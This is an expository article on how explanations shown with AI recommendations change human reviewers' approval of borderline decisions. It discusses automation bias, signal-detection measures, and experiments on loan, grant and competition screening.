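# How explanations of an AI system's method sway human approval of borderline decisions

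## What a person approving an AI decision is shown

In human-AI decision making, an AI system proposes a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. Organisations use it where safety, ethics or law count against full automation, and where people working without help would be slow or make too many mistakes. Along with the proposal, the person often sees an explanation, which may be a sentence about how the system works or a list of reasons for the particular decision. Researchers have run many experiments on how these explanations affect people's judgement. In some, they study whether people accept a different share of the system's proposals when only the explanation changes. This matters most for borderline decisions, which could reasonably go either way.

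A reviewer is the person who must accept or reject a decision proposed by an AI system, and the approval rate is the share of proposed decisions that reviewers accept. A reviewer might be a loan officer signing off a credit score, a doctor weighing a diagnosis that a program suggests, or a moderator deciding whether to remove a comment that software has marked as toxic. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early survey of more than 100 papers, found that the tasks experimenters gave participants included loan approval, medical diagnosis and rating toxic comments.

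The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses three language-processing models to pick out weak applications for its health research grants before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers trained the models on the full texts of earlier proposals and the scores peer reviewers had given them. If all three models independently put a proposal in the bottom class, the system recommends removing it, and two people who have served on earlier selection committees review it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to peer review. In the 2023 call, the system flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The reviewers approved 63 of these removals (64 per cent) and sent the other 35 proposals on to peer review. The foundation still uses this process. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call*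 (2025) reports that 76 of 714 proposals were removed at this stage, and the 2026 edition reports 78 of 800.

A person checks the AI's decision partly because European data protection law, cited by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Applicants may also object if there is no such check. CRANE, a publicly funded British research network, used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity funding call before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported. Academics protested, and within two weeks the network had promised to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

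### Three kinds of information

A *method description* covers how the system works in general, such as what kind of model it is or how its makers built it. A *case explanation* covers why the system reached a particular decision. *Performance information* covers how often the system is right, either overall or on a kind of case.

The Spanish foundation has produced all three. At a workshop after a trial run in 2022, its reviewers asked what criteria the models applied. The answer, a method description, was that the models apply none and only use statistical similarities between a proposal and earlier ones. The reviewers also wanted to know how particular sections of a proposal affected the outcome. The developers have since built case explanations in the form of charts, which score each section against the average for the call and show how the overall score would change without it. The reviewers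 also saw performance information, in the full results of the trial, including the mistakes.

Each kind answers a different question. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM using a bank of questions that users might ask an AI product. The bank has separate headings for "How" (the logic of the whole system), "Why" (this prediction) and "Performance". A reviewer who knows that the models work by similarity still doesn't know which passage led to the decision against the proposal in front of her. Knowing the passage would not tell her how often the models are right about such passages. A system can also have a good track record even if nobody can explain how it works.

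An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on hard cases. In a design study for a tool that predicts adverse events in patients, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), four participants asked about performance, and none of them asked for a standard metric. They wanted to know where the tool would do worse, for instance "how well does it work on non-obvious cases". Suppose a system handles 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones. If it gets 846 of the easy cases and 54 of the hard ones right, it is 90% accurate overall but little better than a coin toss on the hard cases. The overall figure is nearly useless to someone deciding one of those. Accuracy may also be lower in use, since developers usually estimate it on data they have set aside, and Lai and colleagues point out that real cases can differ from those data.

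### A loan just above the cutoff

Take a lender whose system scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 60 or above. One applicant has a moderate income, two years in her present job, modest debts and a late credit card payment last spring. She scores 61. A loan officer has her file and the recommendation to approve, and must accept or reject it. Now let four equally experienced officers receive the same file, the same score and the same recommendation, with a different text underneath:

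- (a) No explanation.
- (b) "This recommendation comes from a statistical model trained on past loans."
- (c) "Counted in favour: income, time in current job, low debt. Counted against: one late payment, short credit history."
- (d) A paragraph from a language model: "The applicant has stable employment and manageable debts. Although she missed a payment date in the spring, this appears to be an isolated event, and on balance the application meets the standard for approval."

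Version (b) is a method description. The same sentence would fit a refusal or a score of 95, so on its own it gives no reason to approve this loan rather than reject it. But an officer who knows that the applicant has just arrived from abroad may infer from it that the past loans probably include few people like her, and trust the score less. The foundation drew a similar lesson for its reviewers. A model that works by similarity may flag a proposal merely because it is unusually innovative, and it is the reviewers' job to recognise such a proposal's value.

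Version (c) is a case explanation, which the officer can check against the file. If it lists low debt and the file contains a second mortgage from last month, she has found a mistake and a good reason to reject. If everything matches, she learns which facts counted and in which direction, but little else that wasn't already in the file. Case explanations can take other forms. Lai and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that she would have received the loan if her income were $10,000 higher. This helps her locate the cutoff but not judge whether it is in the right place.

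Version (d) is also a case explanation. It gives nearly the same facts as (c), but it adds a judgement (the late payment was "isolated") and a conclusion, and it reads like a note from a colleague. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is a faithful explanation, one that correctly reports what produced the score. The language model may have written it after a quite different model did the scoring.

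None of the four contains performance information. If an officer read that 85 in 100 past borrowers with scores between 60 and 62 had repaid their loans, that would be directly relevant to her decision, regardless of the type of model or the factors it used.

### Approval, trust and reliance

The officer can approve a recommendation without accepting the reasons that came with it. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social ventures, had an AI tool screen entries and select reasons for failing them. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that when the tool and the human screeners agreed that an entry should fail, the humans still thought at least one of the tool's reasons was incorrect 53 per cent of the time.

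Trust is an attitude towards the system. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from trustworthiness, a property of the system that would justify the attitude, and from reliance, a decision or action that takes the system's recommendation into account. In practice, one often occurs without another. An officer who would have granted a loan anyway approves it without relying on the system. An officer with sixty files to clear by Friday may rely on a system she does not much trust, since workload, time pressure, effort, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect reliance, as Lai and colleagues note from older research on automation. A third officer trusts the system but rejects the loan because she knows that the applicant's employer is about to close.

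In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a questionnaire about trust is no substitute for counting approvals, and that the count doesn't show how many approvals were warranted. *Overreliance* means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Two groups of reviewers can have the same approval rate while one makes far more of both errors. To test whether the AI's advice changed participants' decisions, 20 of the 22 experiments had them decide alone first, then showed them the AI's answer and let them revise. This is sensible, but deciding first makes people think harder about the case, and a loan officer who gets the file and the recommendation together has no such prompt.

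### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes discounting information that contradicts the machine. People with this bias either overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when an officer passes over a doubtful payslip that the software let through, or act on wrong advice. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Neither finding concerns explanations, but both suggest tendencies that an explanation might have to overcome, or might make worse.

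An observer who knows which outputs were wrong can count cases of overreliance. Automation bias is one possible cause, but it is harder to establish. During the foundation's trial in 2022, when the models ran alongside the ordinary selection without affecting it, two reviewers independently confirmed the removal of a flagged proposal that peer review went on to fund. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suspect that the reviewers agreed with the algorithm because they would have had to justify overruling it. The foundation replies that reviewers should overrule freely, since a needless rescue adds one peer review while a mistaken removal loses a good project. But the reviewers' pile also held 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and two reviewers discarded one of those, though it too won funding. Both projects looked unlike the ones that usually succeed. The reviewers knew that the algorithm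 had flagged most of the pile, which may have influenced how they judged all of it, or they may have misjudged two unusual proposals for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that avoids some of this. Goddard and colleagues proposed it in 2012, and it counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to follow wrong advice. Researchers still disagree about how common the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the outcome, or experts on unfamiliar tasks, and those that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. Bored crowd workers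 guessing who will reoffend are a poor model of a loan officer, though they may be a better model of one at the end of a long day.

### If only the explanation changes

Suppose the lender switches every officer from version (a) to version (d) and changes nothing else. The approval rate for applicants at 61 should change if the new text contains information that bears on whether the loans are sound or the decisions proper, such as a wrong figure, a factor the lender may not lawfully use, or a sign that the model is unsuited to the case. If the text gives no good reason for a change and the rate still rises or falls, that change is *sway*. An observer cannot distinguish sway from a justified change by the approval rate alone, but must also know which recommendations deserved acceptance.

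Experiments have produced mixed results on whether explanations change approval. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people decided whether to grant or deny parole, both with AI advice alone and with AI advice plus explanations about its fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without the explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). The comparison pooled the AI's correct and incorrect decisions and did not examine close cases separately. It also does not rule out an effect, since a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of about 6.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

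The closest thing to a trial of (a) against (d) is a field experiment at MIT Solve by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), described in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a health competition with no AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written reasons. The AI was GPT-4, now an old model, and 72 of the evaluators were experts, according to Harvard Business School's summary. Lane and colleagues report signs that the written reasons may have led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

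Both experiments varied case explanations, as do most of the others. Lai and colleagues complained in 2021 that researchers tended to study help with the single decision and neglected information about the model as a whole. They listed only five studies that gave participants an overview of the model or algorithm. In one, a meeting scheduler came with a note that it examines each sentence separately for phrases about meetings. The newer review by Raees and Papangelis suggests that this pattern has continued. The common interventions it lists include explanations by example and by feature, displays of the AI's uncertainty and second opinions, but no plain description of how the system works. The evidence therefore bears only indirectly on version (b). An experiment that compares (a) with (c) changes the length of the text, the facts shown and the impression that something has reasoned, all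 at once. If approval rises, the experiment cannot show whether the single sentence about a statistical model and past loans would have been enough.

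## Being informed by an explanation and being swayed by it

An explanation *informs* reviewers if it helps them tell the system's right decisions from its wrong ones. It *sways* them if it changes their approval rate without good reason. The same explanation can do both. For example, a list of factors under a loan recommendation may lead an officer to notice a late payment in one file, but also leave her with a vague feeling that somebody has already checked the next ten files.

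Some researchers use "sway" more broadly. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked 167 online workers to predict school pupils' grades, then showed them an AI's prediction, with an explanation for some groups, and let them revise their answers. They called any change from the first answer to the last "sway". Workers who saw predictions from the better of two models made significantly smaller errors after revising, so at least some of their changes were sensible and would not count as sway under the narrower definition.

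### The conditions of a clean test

To test whether an explanation changes approval, an experimenter needs to randomly assign reviewers to receive it or not, and give both groups the same cases, system outputs and statement of the system's accuracy. If reviewers could choose whether to open the explanation, the careful ones might do so more often, and their lower approval rate would look like an effect of the text. If the explanation came with a confidence score, reviewers might be responding to that information about performance instead. Replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that is easier to explain would also make the groups' cases differ, because the simpler model will decide some of them differently.

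These conditions are enough to show that an explanation changed approval. To tell whether it informed reviewers or swayed them, a study also needs a record of which decisions were right, and it needs plenty of wrong ones. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes about one mistake in twenty cases, which is too few to measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes. Even a well-controlled test measures the effect under only one design. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that choices about the set-up can bias participants and change the measured effect considerably. For example, officers who have just seen three mistakes in a row may be wary of the fourth recommendation whatever text comes with it.

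Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants to rate things like trust, confidence and usefulness. A trust rating cannot show whether an explanation informed people or swayed them, because trust may rise when the explanation reveals a sound method and also when it is merely well written. An explanation can also expose a fault in the system, as Visser and colleagues note, and it should then lower trust. An experimenter who counts higher trust as success would give such a useful explanation a poor score. Visser and colleagues also describe research that treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, which one person can hold at the same time. For example, an officer may expect a lot from a model and still check everything it produces, and a single scale from low to high trust cannot record this combination. People may also shift their answers towards what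 seems desirable, a weakness of self-reports that Shafti and colleagues give as a reason for measuring behaviour.

### Discrimination and approval threshold

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe people's use of AI advice with two measures from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of the system's right decisions that reviewers approve, and F the share of its wrong decisions that they approve. Then:

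d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas are based on the idea that reviewers find each proposed decision more or less convincing. Right decisions are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, forming two bell curves of equal width. *Discrimination*, d′, is the distance between the peaks. It is zero if reviewers approve right and wrong decisions equally often. The *approval threshold*, c, is how convincing a decision must be for reviewers to approve it, measured from midway between the peaks. Reviewers are lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive.

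In an invented example, reviewers who see no explanation approve 70 per cent of right decisions and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Other reviewers, assigned at random, judge the same decisions with explanation A or explanation B. A reviewer's verdict is correct if she approves a right decision or rejects a wrong one.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct verdicts if the system is right 80% of the time | Correct verdicts if it is right 40% of the time |
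|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 68% | 64% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 74% | 62% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 78% | 74% |

Both explanations raise approval of right decisions by ten points, but A also raises approval of wrong decisions by ten points. If A had only moved the threshold, F would have reached about 53 per cent. The table shows 50 per cent, so A may have informed reviewers a little. The rest of its effect is sway, provided that the text gave no good reason for leniency. With B, reviewers approve fewer wrong decisions, discrimination nearly doubles and the threshold hardly moves, so B's effect is mostly information.

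Explanation A also makes reviewers more accurate when the system is usually right and less accurate when it is usually wrong, though they learn almost nothing from the explanation in either case. Better results therefore don't prove that an explanation informed anyone. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about earlier experiments in which explanations improved performance, suggesting that the explanations may only have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly.

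A 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews partly supports this doubt. The model was right 87 per cent of the time, while people working alone did barely better than chance. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the results in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over seeing the model's answer alone. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points. Random highlights can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they probably raised accuracy by leading people to follow a model that was much more accurate than they were.

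The value of c depends on which decisions are counted in H and F, so values from different experiments may not be comparable. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets without explanations, people adopted the AI's answer in 34 per cent of such cases when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which is strict. The same people would look far more lenient if cases where they already agreed with the AI counted as approvals. In about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers separated cases in a similar way. They counted how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

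Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions with explanations, covering more than 50,000 decisions from four of the datasets, all collected before 2025. They expected that explanations might improve discrimination and make people more willing to take advice, but found no clear pattern in either.

The threshold may also concern a different question from whether to approve the AI's output. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. The AI's outputs were fixed in advance and right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower for those who saw its recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Neither discrimination nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. But the threshold in this experiment, c,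 is the evidence people needed before they answered "present", whatever the AI had recommended. Someone who answers "present" more readily will reject the AI more often when it recommends "absent". The result shows that advice can shift a standard of evidence while accuracy stays the same, but it does not show that explanations made people readier to approve. The effect of the explanations also cannot be separated from that of the uncertainty signals, because the same group saw both.

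### An experiment with used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a clean test of case explanations. The researchers had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. All the listings came from one pool of 64, the researchers generated the advice beforehand, and three car experts determined the right answers. The researchers randomized whether each participant saw a short written explanation. They also randomized whether each participant saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. They chose the listings by whether these verdicts agreed and whether the price was fair, not by how close the call was, so the experiment does not single out borderline decisions.

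Participants given explanations accepted 74.6 per cent of the right advice and 62.3 per cent of the wrong advice. Those given none accepted 69.9 per cent and 60.0 per cent. Only the rise for right advice was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two rises differed, although the pattern suggests that the explanations informed participants rather than swayed them. The explanations might have reduced the odds of catching wrong advice by as much as 31 per cent or increased them by as much as 20 per cent. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

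The evidence for a moved threshold is stronger when the two extra verdicts are added. From the plainest screen to the fullest, participants went from accepting 67.8 per cent of right advice to 77.4 per cent, and from 56.2 per cent of wrong advice to 64.6 per cent. By the formulas, d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and c fell from −0.31 to −0.56. Participants also made more correct decisions (66.9 per cent, up from 61.8), as expected when people agree more often with advice that is right three times out of four.

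When the extra verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. Showing them changed almost nothing when they conflicted. Agreement did not indicate that the advice was more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had picked the listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

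Whether the participants were swayed depends on whether we judge them by the facts or by what they could reasonably have concluded from the screen. By the facts, they were, because the agreement between the two assessments meant nothing. But nobody had told them this, and outside the laboratory two assessments that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict. Agreement is weaker evidence when both assessments come from the same model, as these did, because they may share its mistakes. Even so, it was not foolish for a buyer to be somewhat reassured by it.

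### What a rational reviewer would do

The second standard is better. Suppose the lender puts this sentence under every recommendation: "The model was trained on data from almost no applicants under 21." This describes the method, but it is also good evidence about a 20-year-old's application, much as the note about past loans was for an applicant newly arrived from abroad. It gives almost no reason to think differently about a 45-year-old.

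Signal detection theory has a standard formula for the best threshold:

best c = ln(B) / d′

B is the share of decisions that are wrong times the cost of approving a wrong one, divided by the share that are right times the cost of rejecting a right one. Suppose recommendations to lend are right 80 per cent of the time for older applicants and 60 per cent for those under 21, and making a bad loan costs twice as much as refusing a good one. For an officer with a d′ of 0.78, the best threshold is then about −0.89 for the older applicants and 0.37 for the younger ones.

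Suppose she used to approve 70 per cent of right and 40 per cent of wrong recommendations for under-21s, and after reading the sentence approves 50 and 22 per cent. Her d′ among these applicants has not changed, while c has gone from −0.14 to 0.39. Her new threshold is almost exactly where it should be, but the two measures alone would make the change look like sway, because only the threshold has moved. If her approvals of 45-year-olds also fall, that part is sway.

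So the amount of sway is the actual change in approval minus the change a rational reviewer would make after reading the same text and file. This can rarely be calculated exactly. The sentence about under-21s does not include the 60 per cent, and sensible officers might differ about how much stricter to be. A reviewer may also object to a method on moral grounds, which is a different kind of good reason.

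The line between informing and swaying depends on how much we assume a rational reviewer knows. To calculate the most that any explanation could achieve, Guo and colleagues use an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the facts in a file, the model's predictions and the real outcomes are related. They prove that a case explanation adds nothing for this reasoner if she already has the prediction and all the facts that the model used, because the software computes the explanation from them. If we judged sway by this reasoner, almost any influence of a case explanation would count, even when it helps a tired officer notice the late payment on page nine. The ideal reasoner wouldn't need the sentence about under-21s either, since she would already know how reliable the model is for them. A fairer standard is a reviewer with an ordinary officer's knowledge and attention who draws sensible conclusions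 from what she reads.

Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld, who hold that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. They reply that a general statement about accuracy can help without verifying any single answer, for instance by warning people that the model is unreliable and that they should use their own knowledge. The sentence about under-21s supports this reply, because it gives the officer a reason to ring the applicant's employer even though it does not let her check the recommendation.

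*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar comparison in terms of payoffs, between a real person and a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often but chooses the best cases in which to do so. If this decision-maker does worse than a rational one without that constraint, the loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any further loss by the real person comes from following it in the wrong cases.

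### Participants who cannot work out the best answer

Comparing people with a rational reviewer is fair only if they had the information such a reviewer would need. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that most experiments on AI advice fail this requirement. Hullman and her colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the tasks had right answers and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best response, and 3 of those did so in only some of their conditions. In 25, the rule for paying participants also differed from the rule for scoring them, so a person could do well by one and badly by the other.

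They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or pass up one that is on time. All of them see the flight's details, a model's prediction and its confidence, and learn that the model is 80 per cent accurate. Half also see how each detail contributed to the prediction. This half follows wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

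But nobody told the participants how common delays are. If the model is equally accurate for late and punctual flights and half of all flights are late, a prediction of delay is right 80 per cent of the time. If only one flight in twenty is late, it is right about 17 per cent of the time, and it is usually sensible to ignore it. The confidence figure doesn't help, because participants can't tell exactly which probability it represents. Hullman and colleagues suggest giving a clearly labelled probability that the prediction is correct for a flight with these details.

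When participants have that information, researchers can trace a poor result to its source. Participants may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or draw the right conclusion and still choose badly. Without that information, their answers partly reflect guesses about what the experimenter had in mind.

Hullman and colleagues argue that real travellers have goals and experience of their own, such as a meeting they must not miss, which don't carry over to an experiment. Leaving the odds out of the task therefore doesn't make it more lifelike, even if real travellers don't know them either. Researchers can then easily mistake participants' confusion about an unclear task for the way people behave in life.

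The critique doesn't affect the causal finding. If people were randomly assigned to see the explanations, researchers can conclude that the explanations caused people to follow more wrong predictions, but not that those people decided badly.

An explanation sways people when it changes their approval without giving them a good reason to change it. If the explanation is empty, meaning that it tells the reader nothing about the decision, an experimenter can often show both the change and the lack of a good reason without knowing the best answer. Participants may start with different beliefs, but random assignment balances these across the groups on average, and an empty explanation gives nobody a reason to change their approval. The exception is a participant who takes the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is well made, which may sometimes be true outside the laboratory.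 If the explanation has real content, the experimenter must work out how much a sensible reader's approval should have changed, and make sure that participants had what they needed to reach that judgment.

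## Borderline decisions and why they are easily tipped

A decision can be borderline because the system's score is close to the cutoff, because experts disagree about the case, or because the rule is open to interpretation. These often occur together, but a case that is borderline in only one of these ways may be harder to tip than it looks.

In a field experiment on MIT Solve's screening of social ventures, GPT-4 scored every entry on five criteria, with a cutoff of 75 per cent for each. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) calls the cutoff somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose it so that the model would screen out more than half of the entries, as the organisers wanted. The scores are not true probabilities, and the model may give the same entry a different score on a second run, so an entry that scored 74 on one criterion could easily have scored 76.

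Expert screeners at MIT Solve routinely disagree. Two of them normally judge each entry separately and meet only if their verdicts differ. Any entry that leads to a meeting is borderline in the sense that two competent people read the same application and reached opposite conclusions.

The fifth criterion, whether an entry is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, is open to interpretation. Two screeners could agree on an entry's strengths and weaknesses and still differ about what "good enough" means.

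Suppose that a service offering medical consultations by video scores 74 on the fourth criterion, which asks whether technology powers the solution. No screener would dispute that it does, and the criterion's wording is clear in this case. Only the score is borderline, and a reviewer should overrule the recommendation without much thought. Conversely, a model may give a very low score to an entry that divides experts evenly. An experimenter who picks borderline cases by the system's score may therefore end up with cases that people find easy.

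### The arithmetic of a lower threshold

If an explanation lowers the approval threshold by 0.3 standard deviations for every case, we can find the new approval rate by converting the old one with the function z, adding 0.3 and converting back.

| Approval rate without the explanation | With it | Rise in approvals | Fall in rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 61.8% | 11.8 points | 24% |
| 84.1% | 90.3% | 6.2 points | 39% |
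| 97.7% | 98.9% | 1.2 points | 53% |

Reviewers' impressions of a case vary from person to person and from day to day, and most of them lie near the average. If the average impression is right at the threshold for approval, lowering the threshold slightly adds many approvals. If the average is two standard deviations above the threshold, nearly everyone already approves, so the same change adds few.

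So the same explanation, with the same effect on every reviewer's standard, raises approval ten times as much for the borderline case as for the clear one. A larger rise in percentage points on borderline cases therefore doesn't show that explanations work differently there. Counting rejections could mislead a researcher in the opposite direction. The last column shows that the explanation halved rejections in the clear case and removed only a quarter of them in the borderline one, so the researcher might conclude that explanations are most powerful when the answer is obvious. To find out whether an explanation works differently, a researcher has to compare the shifts measured in standard deviations.

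Many of the extra approvals can come from clear cases. With the approval rates in the table, the explanation would add about 11 approvals among 900 clear cases and 12 among 100 borderline ones. The extra approvals of clear cases will mostly be correct, though, if the cases are clear for good reason.

An approval rate of 50 per cent can also be misleading, because reviewers may disagree with each other without being individually unsure. Suppose half of the loan officers are almost certain to approve a certain kind of application (97.7 per cent) and the other half are almost certain to reject it, because they read the lender's rule differently. Together they approve half of these applications. If an explanation lowers everyone's threshold by 0.3, the first group's approval rate rises to 98.9 per cent and the second's rises from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, so the overall rate rises by less than two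 percentage points. To distinguish this from a case where every reviewer is unsure, an experimenter needs to know how sure each reviewer is, or to have the same reviewer judge several similar cases.

### How a text might tip a wavering reviewer

Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, a person takes in noisy evidence bit by bit, and the running total wanders until it reaches a line marked "approve" or a line marked "reject". The chance of approval is:

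p = (1 − e^(−ks)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Here s is the reviewer's starting point, from 0 at the reject line to 1 at the approve line, and k is how strongly the file favours approval relative to the noise. If the file is evenly balanced, k is zero and p equals s. An explanation that starts the reviewer closer to approval, moving s from 0.5 to 0.6, then raises approval from 50 to 60 per cent. If the file strongly favours approval, with a k of 8, the same shift raises approval only from 98.2 to 99.2 per cent. The pattern is much the same as in the table, although the theory behind it is different.

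The text might instead act as more evidence, which would change k. Approval rates alone can hardly distinguish the two possibilities, but decision times might. A head start matters most in quick decisions, because in slow ones the evidence has time to outweigh it. If reviewers keep counting the text as evidence, its effect should last even in slow decisions. Psychologists developed the model for choices that take a second or two, so it is only a rough guide to someone who spends two minutes on an application.

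A reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology model of when an AI assistant makes a team more accurate and when it makes the team less accurate. The model concerns correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. This mistake is easy to make with written reasons, since they mostly repeat what is in the file. A loan officer who reads about a steady job in the application, and again in the written reasons below it, may count it as two points in the applicant's favour.

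However, double counting does not always tip a balanced case. If the text repeats the file's strengths and weaknesses in proportion, counting them twice only exaggerates any existing lean, and a balanced file has none. Double counting tips the case if the text emphasizes one side, as the reasons given with a recommendation usually do because they are written to support it.

### The experiment at MIT Solve

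Lane and colleagues' experiment is the best test so far of how written reasons affect judgements that are open to interpretation. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries submitted to a health competition in 2024, and 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about them. Each screener worked under two of three conditions (no AI, recommendations alone, or recommendations with reasons), in random order. About 21 people judged each entry in each condition. The entries and recommendations were the same in both AI conditions, so the only difference was whether screeners saw reasons for each recommendation.

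Lane and colleagues say that the reasons do not reveal how the model works or record how it decided. They describe the text as a plausible narrative produced by the same statistical process as the recommendation, so it gives reviewers an argument about the entry. The text may still have influenced the score, because the model wrote its reasoning first.

The researchers divided the criteria after interviewing MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners, who considered two of them subjective: whether an entry is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough. The staff considered the other three objective: whether there is at least a prototype, whether the entry addresses the challenge question, and whether technology powers it. The division is a little rough, since people can disagree about whether a project addresses a question.

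The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommended failing an entry, screeners accepted the recommendation by failing it. Screeners without AI never saw a recommendation, so their figures show how often they happened to agree with it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Entries | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
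| Pass | 20 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The AI's recommendation, with or without reasons, made a larger difference than the reasons did. Reasons added nothing when the AI recommended passing an entry, and made no significant difference when it recommended failing one on objective criteria. When it recommended failing one on subjective criteria, reasons raised approval by nearly 12 percentage points (p = 0.006).

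Different starting levels of acceptance do not fully explain why reasons affected subjective and objective rejections differently. Acceptance of the subjective rejections was close to 50 per cent, where any shift in the threshold produces a larger change in percentage points than it does above 80 per cent, where acceptance of the objective ones began. Converted to z-scores, the figures show that reasons lowered the threshold for accepting subjective rejections by about 0.29 standard deviations. The same shift would have raised acceptance of the objective rejections from 82 to about 89 per cent, but it fell to 79. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap between the two effects at two and a half standard errors. This overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every decision as independent, when each screener judged many entries and only 28 entries were rejected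 in total. The difference is probably real, but it could depend on a few unusual applications.

The effect may also have little to do with subjectivity. Without AI, people would have passed three-quarters of the entries that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, so these recommendations must have been surprising. Perhaps people want reasons for a surprising rejection on either kind of criterion, and don't need them for one they half expected. Lane and colleagues did not assign entries to be subjective or objective, and drew them at random without selecting close calls. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

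Even the order of work affected the verdicts. In the second half of a session, screeners spent about 25 seconds less on each entry, and their pass rate was about 5 percentage points lower. The gap between the two AI conditions was just as large, with an overall pass rate of 62 per cent with recommendations alone and 57 per cent with reasons. Without AI, the rate was 68 per cent.

#### Experts and students

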